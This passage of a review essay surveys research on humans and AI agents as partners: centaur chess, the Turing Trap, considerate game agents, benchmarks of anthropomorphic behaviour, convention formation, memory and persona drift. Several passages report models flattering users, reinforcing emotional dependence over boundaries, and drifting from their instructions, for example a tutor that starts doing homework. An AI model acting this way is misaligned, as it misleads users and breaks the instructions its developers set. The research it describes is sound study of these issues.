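| Accuracy alone | 82% | 80% |
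| Team's points | 40 + 30 = 70 | 60 + 20 = 80 |

Agent A is more accurate, but its extra correct answers come in cases the person solves anyway, so Agent B saves the person more work.

Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction models on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained the models to maximise the team's expected points instead of their own accuracy. On the hospital data, one model's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the expected score is higher when a model is more confident. When the researchers counted actual right and wrong decisions, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it also fell on the other three real datasets.

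The argument is sound, but training this way did not produce the benefit on real data. The users were also simulated and followed the threshold exactly, whereas real people may distrust a confident agent, or accept an unsure one because they are in a hurry.

### Mixed teams in chess

Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments was open to people playing alone, programs, and "centaurs" (a person and a program working together). Centaurs consistently finished first, although the best programs were already stronger than any human. Centaur players said it was important to know what they did better than their program and what it did better than them.

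Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built a simplified version of such a team. Maia stood in for the person. Its partner was Leela, which learned by self-play instead of from human games. Neither looked ahead. If they chose the same move, the team played it, and if they disagreed, a "manager" decided between them. The researchers tried several managers:

- **An expert.** A strong version of Stockfish rated both moves and picked the one it considered better.
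- **A trained manager.** A neural network looked at the position, without seeing either move, and picked a partner. It had learned from games that the researchers played out both ways, once with each partner's move.
- **An "oracle".** This manager simulated how the game would continue after each move, using an exact model of the opponent.

Each team played 1,000 games against a weaker version of Stockfish. A win counted as 1 and a draw as half. These are the results when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

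| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team with the expert manager | up to 0.501 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.544 |
| Team with the oracle | 0.799 |

The expert would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent if it had chosen every move itself, but it was a worse manager than a network with much less chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because the expert, like other engines, rated each move as if excellent moves would follow it, even though Maia might choose the later moves. The trained manager had learned which positions suited which partner, but the researchers could not reduce what it had learned to a simple rule, such as "trust Maia when the king is in danger".

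They then paired the same Maia with stronger versions of Leela. With the first of these, both managers still beat Leela playing alone, though the trained manager did so only narrowly. With the two strongest versions, neither manager beat Leela playing alone. The oracle still made large gains while using Maia's moves sparingly. A weaker partner may therefore help only in a few important positions, which are hard to recognise.

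The oracle's score probably overstates how much a team could gain from the players' different strengths. The oracle knew how the opponent would reply, which would help it choose between any two reasonable moves. There was also no comparison team of two different engines, so the gains may have come from having two different players rather than from one of them being human-like. No people took part either, and a person who saw Leela's move might realise why it was better and change their mind, which Maia cannot do.

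### Must a useful partner be hard to predict?

Collins and colleagues present the designer's problem as a diagram with two axes: how easily a person can predict and understand the agent, and how well the agent complements the person's limitations. In their example, someone needs help with a proof. An agent that is only easy to understand lists theorems the person already knows, while one that only complements the person produces a line of dense notation they can't use. A partner that does well on both axes suggests an intermediate result that builds on the person's own sketch, and the person then tries to work that result into the proof. Collins and colleagues think designers may have to give up some of one quality to get more of the other.

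An agent can be predictable and still tell people things they don't know, because people can predict how reliable its answers are without predicting the answers themselves. If they could fully predict an answer, they wouldn't need to ask for it. Hardly anyone can predict what a calculator will show for 4,817 × 362, but everyone can predict that it will be right. A doctor whose agent reads X-rays needs to know which kinds it misreads, but doesn't need to predict what it will say about each one. People do need to predict exactly what an agent will do when both must follow the same convention, such as which side of a corridor to walk on.

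An agent's skill could still be a problem if its partner cannot follow up on what it does. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested this by teaming a strong chess engine with the weakest version of Maia. A coin toss before each move decided which of them played it, and they could not consult each other. The engine therefore had to leave positions that Maia could handle.

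The most successful engine used models of the other players to work out what was likely to happen over the next two moves. Paired with a Maia, it scored 66.5% against Leela and an identical Maia, even though it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

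In a second game, the engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose which one to move and where. The best engine, a version of Maia that could look ahead, scored 60% against Leela's team but less than 1% against Leela alone. Without the engine, the ordinary Maia chose every move and scored 40%. Similarity to the partner helped in this game, but only when the engine could also look ahead.

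In these games, the engines had to give up some strength to become better partners. They did not have to copy their partners, but they did have to be designed for the kind of partner they had. Hamade and colleagues also tested the first game's best engine with models of 23 individual players, whose moves it still predicted using a general version of Maia. It did significantly better than Leela with 18 of them, although its median score was only 53.3%. When the partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia, engines designed for Maia lost.

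Some of the advantage came from setting traps for the other team's weak player, which has no equivalent when a person and an agent write a report together. The study also covers only part of what Collins and colleagues mean by predictability. It tests whether a weaker player can continue from the agent's moves, but unlike a person, Maia cannot form expectations about its partner or lose trust in it.

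### Does imitating people encourage replacing them?

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives an economic reason to build AI that differs from people. When a machine can do what a worker does, the employer can manage without the worker, who loses bargaining power. As wealth becomes more concentrated, so does political power, and the people who have lost out can no longer do much about it, which is the trap. But a machine that lets workers do something new, as a bulldozer does for a builder, makes them more valuable.

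Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation produces less wealth in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts but no modern medicine. Even so, he thinks people have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to copy human skills because they know the task is possible. Managers can replace one worker at a time without reorganising the business. United States taxes also favour capital over labour, with a top federal rate in 2021 of 37% on income from work but 20% on long-term capital gains.

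In this argument, an agent threatens workers if it can do their tasks, whether or not it does them in a human way. The automatic telephone switch did not behave like a telephone operator, but it nearly eliminated a job that had employed over 200,000 Americans. The argument therefore applies more directly to human-level agents than to human-like ones. Brynjolfsson also points out that workers own the knowledge in their heads, but somebody else can own that knowledge once it is digitised. This point is more closely connected to human-like agents, because behaviour cloning turns records of a worker's decisions into an agent that the employer can own.

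Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for many others. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps made this skill much less valuable, and the drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could now do similar work.

Their model shows when this raises wages overall. A job consists of a specialised task and a general one, and each worker has two hours. A specialist who does both tasks produces 1 unit. Other workers can do only the general task well, so they work elsewhere for a wage of w an hour. If AI takes over the specialised task, everyone can spend both hours on the general one. Splitting the job reduces output by a share β, and the AI costs a share c of what remains, so each worker produces

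2(1 − β)(1 − c)

With β = 0.4 and c = 0.25, this is 0.9. If w is 0.3, the other workers' earnings rise from 0.6 to as much as 0.9, while specialists who had earned the full 1 unit lose a tenth of their income. Workers as a whole are clearly better off if there are twice as many other workers as specialists, but worse off if everyone was a specialist to begin with.

This is a good answer to the claim that automation *necessarily* hurts workers. But the model assumes that firms can sell everything the new workers produce without cutting prices, and that people still do the general task. Self-driving cars would remove that task from the taxi job as well.

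Recent employment figures fit Brynjolfsson's argument somewhat better. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. Where they mainly used it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

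If automation were opening skilled jobs to less experienced people, young workers should have been among the first to benefit. They may still have found new opportunities in other occupations, as many drivers did outside the traditional taxi trade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, which partly predates ChatGPT and shrinks when they account for education. They also classify jobs by how people use AI, so their data cannot show whether workers' jobs would be more secure if the AI behaved less like the workers.

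## Which human-like behaviours do people want from an AI partner?

An agent with complementary strengths is of little use to people who would rather not work with it. Someone drafting a report might like an agent to stay out of a paragraph they are still writing, as a tactful colleague would, but be put off if it said that it also used to get nervous before deadlines. Both behaviours are human-like. The first is considerate conduct in the task, which an agent can show without seeming like a person. The second is anthropomorphic behaviour, which invites people to see a person in the system. People seem to want considerate conduct fairly consistently, but their views on anthropomorphic behaviour depend on what the agent says and who is judging it.

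### Keeping out of the way

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) tested considerate behaviour with a game in which a person and an agent share a circular arena crossed by moving targets. Targets are worth up to 15 points. The person clicks on one, and their avatar heads for the best place to intercept it. Both players' points count towards a team score, but only one player can catch each target, so if both chase the same one, one of them wastes the trip.

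All five agents in the study used the same basic program, which planned up to three catches ahead. They differed in how they took account of the person. Each of the 287 people in the analysis played with two of the agents and chose a favourite, once with at most 5 targets in the arena at a time and once with at most 15.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen (5 targets) | Chosen (15 targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
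| Ignorant | Ignores what the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the person's target and any others on their way to it | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before each new target for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

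People clearly disliked the Ignorant agent, although it scored more points than any other agent. One participant liked a different agent because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target". Giving way like this lowered the team's score very little. With few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest, closely followed by teams with the Omit agent. With many targets, teams with the Omit agent were slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance.

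Whether a behaviour is considerate also depends on the situation. When targets were scarce, the Bottom-Feeder left all the valuable ones to the person. When targets were plentiful, it wasted time on ones that neither player needed to bother with, and people rated it the least competent of the five.

The Delay agent had a human-like limit on its speed. It based its pauses on the person's last five response times, so that it would not win simply by acting faster. With few targets, people scored more points of their own alongside this agent than alongside any other, but they chose it only about half the time. In direct comparisons with the Omit agent, which was just as considerate but didn't pause, people preferred the Omit agent 77% of the time with few targets and 65% with many. Each pairing had only about 30 people, so these figures are rough, but they give no sign that people wanted the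 agent to be as slow as they were.

### Why people chose one agent over another

Mayer and colleagues analysed the choices with a model in which the odds of choosing agent X over agent Y depend on the difference between their utilities, U:

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = U_X − U_Y

An agent's utility is a weighted sum of measures such as its score, the person's score, the gap between the two, and how often the agent took a target that the person had already claimed. If two agents have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one agent's utility is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%.

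The gap between a person's score and the agent's predicted which agent they chose, but neither score did by itself. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. The evidence for an effect of the gap was moderate when there were few targets (a Bayes factor of 7, meaning the data were seven times more likely with an effect than without one) and very strong when there were many (a Bayes factor of 272). When there were few targets, people also avoided agents that took targets from them.

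These results do not show that performance is irrelevant. The Bayes factors for the two scores were between 0.8 and 1.4, so close to 1 that the data barely favour either answer. Performance also mattered in one respect, since the gap between the two scores had an effect, and getting far ahead of the person counted against an agent.

People's ratings of the agents predicted 84% of their choices with few targets and 81% with many, compared with 62% for scores and other objective measures. But people gave these ratings just before choosing, so some may have rated an agent highly because they had already decided to pick it.

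One of the ratings that predicted people's choices was how similar the agent's playing style was to their own. This may not mean that they prefer human-like agents, because by "similar" they may have meant little more than "considerate". With many targets, they rated the Ignorant agent as significantly less similar to themselves than the Omit agent, although the only difference between the two is that Omit leaves the person's targets alone.

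### Writing with an agent

In the game, the agent could see which target the person had clicked, but a writing agent has to guess what the writer is about to do, which makes it harder to be considerate. *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, the 2026 writing study, compared three versions of a text editor that had a GPT-4o agent. Before building them, the researchers watched eight colleagues edit someone else's essay. The colleagues generally avoided changing the text directly, out of politeness, so the agent too made suggestions that the writer could accept or reject.

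Each of the 48 participants wrote an essay with one version of the agent and rated it, then tried the other two versions on shorter pieces. The first score below is for how well the agent communicated as a partner, and the second is for the agent overall, including how much people trusted it and enjoyed using it.

| When the agent makes suggestions | Visible cursor | Score as a partner | General score |
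|---|---|---|---|
| When the writer asks | No | 76.3 | −4.4 |
| While the writer is typing | No | 64.7 | −12.1 |
| While the writer is typing | Yes, and it types letter by letter | 77.4 | 1.9 |

In interviews, participants said that getting suggestions as they typed was efficient but distracting. Some suggestions were for things they were about to write anyway. The agent's moving cursor showed them where it was working, so they could keep working elsewhere. But it also made some feel watched, and others stopped typing to see what the agent would do next.

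Most participants said that a tool did not need to seem human, but the most human-like version scored about as well as the most machine-like one, and the version in between scored worst. The researchers suggest that the in-between version led people to expect human-like communication that it couldn't provide, and they advise designers to make an agent either fully human-like or fully machine-like. A simpler explanation is that the in-between version interrupted people without showing them what it was doing. Either explanation fits the results, because the cursor both showed where the agent was working and imitated human typing. Highlighting the paragraph the agent was reading might have helped as much without making people feel watched. Each group also had only 16 people, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

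### AnthroBench and INTIMA

Designers added the cursor on purpose, but language models also show many human-like behaviours in ordinary conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, which counts 14 of these behaviours, such as expressing empathy, claiming emotions or referring to a personal history. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each conversation had five turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. Three language models judged the replies.

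All four models behaved similarly. More than half of their messages validated the user's feelings, and more than half used words such as "I". For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a test of only one reply would miss many of them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,101 people chat with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to show many of these behaviours and the second to show few. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours make a system seem more human. It doesn't show whether people like them, because the researchers did not ask which version people would rather use.

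*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond when a user treats them as a companion. Its 368 test messages are based on common behaviours identified in 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship. In one message, the user says the AI is the only one who truly understands them. A reply can reinforce companionship (for example, by promising to be there at any time), maintain a boundary (for example, by encouraging the user to see friends), or do both. Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and a Claude 4 model all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

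Researchers still use both benchmarks. For instance, *Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026) applied them to conversations in which users disclose personal matters, using a different panel of judges.

### How models behave in 21,000 conversations

The largest study of the three, by Kim, Bowler and Gatys (2026), in *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, combines AnthroBench's multi-turn approach with INTIMA's interest in boundaries, and adds people's opinions of the behaviours. The authors, who work at Apple, divide 14 behaviours into three classes:

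- **Self-referential:** claiming to have thoughts or feelings, a human identity, or a body.
- **Relationship-building:** agreeing, showing empathy, claiming to have something in common with the user, claiming or seeking a relationship, showing curiosity about the user, and remembering earlier conversations.
- **Boundary-maintaining:** refusing a request, changing the subject, admitting limitations, rejecting human qualities, and suggesting other sources of help.

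The researchers collected 1,050 opening messages for seven kinds of conversation: advice, small talk, companionship, emotional support, exploring what the AI is like, role-play and romance. A third of the messages came from people recruited for the study, a third from records of real conversations and a third from a language model that was given human examples. They rejected another set, which a model had written without such examples, because the messages were unlike human ones and led to different results.

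GPT-5 mini then played five types of user, including one who was isolated, one who thought badly of themselves and one who insisted that the AI was just software. It talked with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and the older GPT-4o. The researchers generated 1,050 × 5 × 4 = 21,000 conversations of five turns each in March and April 2026.

Empathy was the most common behaviour in all four models, and more than twice as common with emotionally vulnerable users. Models claimed human qualities most often in role-play and romance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked highest for all three kinds of behaviour, so a model can be both unusually warm and unusually ready to set limits, which an overall score for human-likeness would hide.

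### Can language models recognise these behaviours?

These results depend on three judges, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, which decided by majority vote whether each behaviour was present. To check them, the researchers had three people label each of 1,077 turns. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because most of the behaviours are rare and a judge that never detected anything would usually be right. They therefore used

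F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judges' detections that matched the human labels, and recall is the share of the behaviours people labelled that the judges also found. For memory, precision was 37.5% and recall was 60%, so F1 was only 46%, compared with an average of 80% across the 14 behaviours. The judges were very good at recognising refusals (98%) and admissions of limitations (93%), but fairly unreliable at recognising claims of a human identity (69%) and of having something in common with the user (70%).

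The human labels were not a firm standard either. Pairs of people agreed on 88% of the labels, but mostly because they agreed that a behaviour was absent. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for the three models. If people often disagree about whether a reply shows empathy, no judge can match all of them. The main findings in the conversations still held when Kim and colleagues used the human labels instead.

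### What people found appropriate

The people who labelled the turns also rated how appropriate each behaviour was, first as part of the AI's reply and then as if a person had written the same words. They rated boundary-maintaining behaviours as more appropriate from an AI, and self-referential and relationship-building behaviours as more appropriate from a person. The differences were largest for claims to have feelings, a human identity, a body or a relationship with the user.

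People also rated how helpful each reply was and how it might affect the user. Replies with any of those four claims got lower ratings on both, and replies with empathy or agreement got higher ones. Refusing or changing the subject made a reply seem less helpful but not worse for the user.

Empathy seemed more natural from a person, but people still welcomed it from an AI. Of 691 ratings of empathy in the AI's replies, 86% were "appropriate" or "slightly appropriate". People rated agreement about as highly, although some objected when it turned into flattery or supported a bad decision, such as gambling away an inheritance. One person distinguished "I'm here for you", which might make a user emotionally reliant on the AI, from "I'm here to help".

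The links between behaviours and helpfulness do not show what caused the higher or lower ratings, because the analysis did not account for the kind of conversation. Claims to have feelings are most common in romance and role-play, so people may have rated some replies lower because they disliked the whole conversation.

The ratings also came from employees of a US technology company, who read conversations between two language models instead of taking part themselves. This probably matters most for role-play. Kim and colleagues suggest that people might expect an AI to claim to be human in role-play, yet the raters found self-referential behaviour less appropriate there than in requests for advice. A user who asks an AI to play a character presumably wants it to talk about itself as that character. The study is therefore better evidence of what people approve of in an AI than of what users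 want from one.

### Changing the behaviour with instructions

Kim and colleagues used the ratings to write guidelines for a model. It should avoid the four claims that people disliked, but keep its empathy, agreement and boundaries as they were. The researchers tried to achieve this through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. They wrote one prompt by hand and produced another by automatic optimisation:

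1. GPT-4.1 mini answers a batch of 14 messages under the current prompt.
2. GPT-5.2 judges which behaviours appear in the replies.
3. A program compares how often each behaviour appears with its target, which is zero for the four unwanted claims and the model's usual rate for the behaviours to keep.
4. GPT-5.4 reads the results and proposes a new prompt.

The process produced 20 candidate prompts. The researchers tested the best of them, together with the handwritten prompt, on 525 new messages.

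| Behaviour | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Four unwanted claims, average rate (4.7% without either prompt) | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Empathy | up 8.0 points | about the same |
| Admitting limitations | up 12.6 points | about the same |
| Curiosity about the user | up 3.4 points | down 7.6 points |

Both prompts reduced the unwanted claims, as intended. The handwritten prompt also made the model more empathetic and much more likely to mention its limitations, though neither was meant to change. This is probably because the prompt told the model to be "warm, empathetic, and supportive" and to state what it could and could not do.

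As a side effect, the optimised prompt also discouraged follow-up questions, and the model showed less curiosity about the user. Nothing in the optimisation prevented this, because it had no target for curiosity. This could be a real loss for an agent meant to work with people; CollabLLM was useful because it asked the right questions.

The test covered only the first reply in each conversation, so the prompts might work less well in later replies, where many human-like behaviours first appear. It also only counted behaviours and did not have people compare the new replies with the old ones, so it is unknown whether people would prefer the new ones.

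### When people liked the warmer agent

There is some evidence that people like more human-like agents in joint tasks. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CollabBench*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to help a partner find objects around a simulated house. DeepSeek-V3.1 played partners with different personalities, such as an anxious player who needed reassurance. The model earned one reward for finishing the task efficiently and another at each step for its treatment of the partner:

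affective reward = valid format + sending a message + judge's score

The first two parts are worth 1 point each if the model does them and 0 otherwise. Another language model scores the third from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy.

Fifteen people then played with the original model, a version trained only for efficiency and a version trained with both rewards. Both trained versions finished the task in significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the version trained with both rewards much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the efficiency-only version as efficient but cold.

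It is less clear that they were responding to its *warmth*. Under this reward, sending any message earns as much as the judge's highest possible score for kindness. In the simulations, models trained only for efficiency gradually stopped communicating and played as if they were alone. So people may have preferred a partner that told them what it was doing over one that hardly spoke. *CollabBench* did not include a version that communicated just as often in a neutral tone, which would have helped to settle this. There were also only 15 participants. Their average age was about 22, and 12 were men.

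*It Felt a Bit Eerie* cites earlier work by Zhou and Hu, who found that small human-like typing habits, such as hesitating and self-correcting, can make a language model seem more natural and trustworthy. But a model can seem trustworthy without being reliable, and its hesitation is useful to the user only when it reflects actual uncertainty.

### Why the findings differ

The players in *CollabBench* and the readers in Kim and colleagues' study both responded well to empathy, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to. The readers disliked claims about what the agent is, such as a person with feelings or a friend. An agent can say that a task sounds frustrating without claiming to be frustrated itself.

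Differences between tasks explain some of the remaining disagreement. Two players searching a house need to know which rooms the other has checked, so a talkative partner is useful. A writer mid-sentence mostly needs to concentrate, and even a good suggestion can be unwelcome. The pace of the task seems to matter too. In *CollabBench*, language models scored better on how they treated their partner in the slow household game than in a version of Overcooked, where badly timed actions disrupted play. However, a language model assigned these scores, not the players.

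How researchers measure preference also matters. Mayer and colleagues had people choose between two partners they had just played with, which is close to the decision a user would make. Qian and colleagues collected ratings of trust and empathy, and an agent trained to seem caring is likely to score well on these. Kim and colleagues asked readers to judge what was appropriate for somebody else. In the writing study, interviews and questionnaires gave different impressions of the same agents. All the studies with real users were also short, so they cannot show whether a friendly manner becomes more welcome or more irritating over time.

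None of these studies varied considerate conduct independently of outward signs of being a person. Mayer and colleagues' game would suit such a test. The Ignorant and Omit agents could each send either plain messages about their next target or the same information with friendly remarks and claims of feelings. If people chose the Omit agent with either kind of message, developers would have good reason to work on conduct first. If friendly messages made people willing to put up with the Ignorant agent, a pleasant manner could be keeping them from noticing that it is a bad partner.

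## What changes when people and agents work together for weeks or months?

People may enjoy an agent's friendly manner for ten minutes but find it grating after ten weeks. An agent that seems awkward at first may also become easier to work with. As partners build a shared history, they can say less and still understand each other. Both also change over time, so what an agent learned about someone in March may be wrong by June.

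### How partners come to need fewer words

People quickly build up a private vocabulary. Psychologists study this with repeated reference games, in which one person describes the same abstract shapes again and again so that another can pick them out. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who begins with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, says only "martini".

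Suppose Ana is describing this shape to Ben. The first time, she types the whole phrase. Ben asks if she means the one with the long stem, she says yes, and he picks the right shape. The second time the shape comes up, she types "the martini glass in the stand", and he picks it at once. The third time she types "martini glass", and from then on just "martini". Someone who joined them now probably wouldn't know which shape she meant.

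Hawkins and colleagues explain the shortening as a trade-off between being understood and saving effort. In simplified form, the value of a description is

U = (1 − w) × log(chance that the listener picks the right shape) − w × (number of words)

where w is the weight the speaker puts on effort. Suppose w is 0.1, and Ben's first correct choice makes Ana more confident that he connects the word "martini" with the shape. With natural logarithms, her options look like this:

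| Description | Chance of success at first | Value at first | Chance of success later | Value later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phrase (8 words) | 90% | −0.89 | 95% | −0.85 |
| "Martini" (1 word) | 30% | −1.18 | 60% | −0.56 |

The whole phrase works better at first, but the single word soon becomes the better choice. Ana uses Bayes' rule to infer from Ben's choices what words mean to him, much as an observer infers a colleague's goal from their actions. She starts with what she expects of people in general, then keeps a separate estimate for each partner. This fits a 1992 experiment in which Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions. If several partners in turn come to accept "martini", Ana's general expectation changes too, and she may try the word on a stranger.

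### Do language models do the same?

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) adapted these games for language models that can process images. According to *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), the models did nearly as well as people when listening but had trouble shortening their own descriptions when speaking.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in October 2025. In the first experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds with another person or with GPT-5, and GPT-5 also played with copies of itself. Each of ten shapes came up five times. The last column shows how much the words in a description overlapped with those in the previous description of the same shape, on a scale from 0 to 1.

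| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | from 81% to 93% | from 20 to 6 | from 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | from 56% to 99% | from 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | from 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end | from 0.23 to 0.30 |

The pairs of GPT-5 copies learned to understand each other but didn't use fewer words, while the mixed pairs remained poor at both understanding each other and shortening their descriptions. Part of the reason may be that people and GPT-5 interpreted the shapes differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with only 5% in pairs of GPT-5 copies. The copies' other descriptions were mostly about triangles and angles.

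In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became about as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human, which is no different from guessing. Yet pairs of a person and GPT-5 still made more mistakes and reused fewer words than pairs of people.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs matched pictures of baskets over four rounds. Partners could discuss each description freely, which should have made it easier to agree on names. The accuracy of human pairs rose by about 4 percentage points a round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points a round. GPT-5.2 shortened its descriptions but reused fewer of its earlier words, so its partners had to interpret brief descriptions they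 had not seen before. Only 17 pairs had GPT-5.2 describing baskets to a person. The researchers had also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick, so GPT-5.2 might do better with more time.

Even when two copies of a model do use the same words, they may not have learned them from each other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial pairs, which combined one player's messages from one real pair with another player's messages from a different pair. Both players had described the same shape at about the same stage, but they had no shared history. Human players' wording overlapped less in the artificial pairs than in the real ones. GPT-5's overlapped just as much in both, so the copies were apparently using words that either would have chosen anyway.

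This seems to conflict with the view of Jones and colleagues, who cite a starting accuracy of only 56% as evidence that their GPT-5 pairs formed real conventions. But Wang and colleagues used a setting with much more reasoning, and their pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds, so they had little reason to agree on new names.

Models may also fail to shorten their descriptions because they aren't penalised for length. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to be both brief and understood. The model wrote four descriptions of each picture for a simulated listener, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. When the trained model described photographs to people, its messages got 41% shorter over the game, while success rose by about 15%. Training for success alone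 made messages slightly longer, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand. The games had only four pictures and 20 rounds, but they show that models can learn to shorten their messages without further data from people.

In a partnership that lasts months, private words also have to carry over from one conversation to the next. *Private Etymology* (2026) proposes that a person and an AI system keep a set of private symbols that they can revise over time, which requires the system to have a memory.

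### How agents remember

A language model does not normally learn from its conversations while people are using it. It can use only what it learned in training and the text it is currently given, called its context. The simplest way to give an agent a memory is to put all its earlier conversations back into the context. When these get too long, the agent can replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. It can also save notes in a file or database and look up the ones that seem relevant.

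A summary may leave out a detail that matters next month, and a search may miss a note because the new request uses different words. Keeping everything avoids both problems, but the agent then reads old instructions alongside the ones that replaced them.

A basic memory test puts a fact early in a long history and asks about it later. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the result depended heavily on where the fact appeared in the text. A long-term partner has to do more than recall facts. Suppose Ana asks for weekly summaries in March and mentions in May that she has stopped reading them. An agent that keeps sending them is a bad partner, even if it can repeat her March request word for word. A useful test would therefore change some facts along the way and look at what the agent does in response.

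According to the announcement for *Lifelong Agents*, an April 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, current systems struggle to adapt to users' changing needs because developers train them once and then release them. The workshop's research topics include memory and ways to test whether agents stay reliable over long periods.

### Recovering from misunderstandings

Partners can draw different lessons from the same misunderstanding. Suppose Ana and Ben are playing a game in which she describes a shape and he tries to pick it out. She types "martini", he picks a shape that looks like a lamp, and the game then shows the right answer. Ben learns which shape Ana calls "martini", while Ana learns that Ben connects the word with the lamp shape. Next time, she may avoid the word even though he now understands it.

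Hawkins and colleagues suggest that forgetting helps people get past such mistakes. In their model, evidence from τ rounds ago has a weight of β^τ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, a mistake from ten rounds ago counts about a tenth as much as a new one. Recent evidence is also more useful when the partner is changing, as Ben is.

Language models seem to be worse at this kind of repair. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, speakers generally stayed closer to their previous description of a shape if it had worked. The exception was GPT-5 describing shapes to a person, where success made no significant difference. The instructions to write more like a person corrected this. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of chat logs in which language models took steps to establish shared understanding far less often than people did, and early failures to take these steps predicted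 poor performance later in the conversation.

### Does an agent keep the same character?

People who rely on an agent for months need it to behave fairly consistently. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a gradual change in a model's character during a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) measures it by asking the same question at several points and turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning:

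drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity(answer at turn t, first answer)

The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the answers diverge. This measure counts every change as drift, including a sensible change of mind. *Stable Personas* (2026) compares a model's ratings of itself with observers' ratings, which can show whether the model still behaves as it describes itself.

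Drift can begin early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In December 2025, Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported on seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They told each model to play a fictional character, such as the computer HAL 9000. As the conversations went on, the models played their characters less well, and their answers to a personality test moved towards the ones they gave with no character. This happened more when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they interviewed the character. The conversations fit in every model's context, so the models still had their instructions but followed them less closely.

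A company might tell an agent to act as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers. The agent could gradually turn into an ordinary assistant that does the student's homework.

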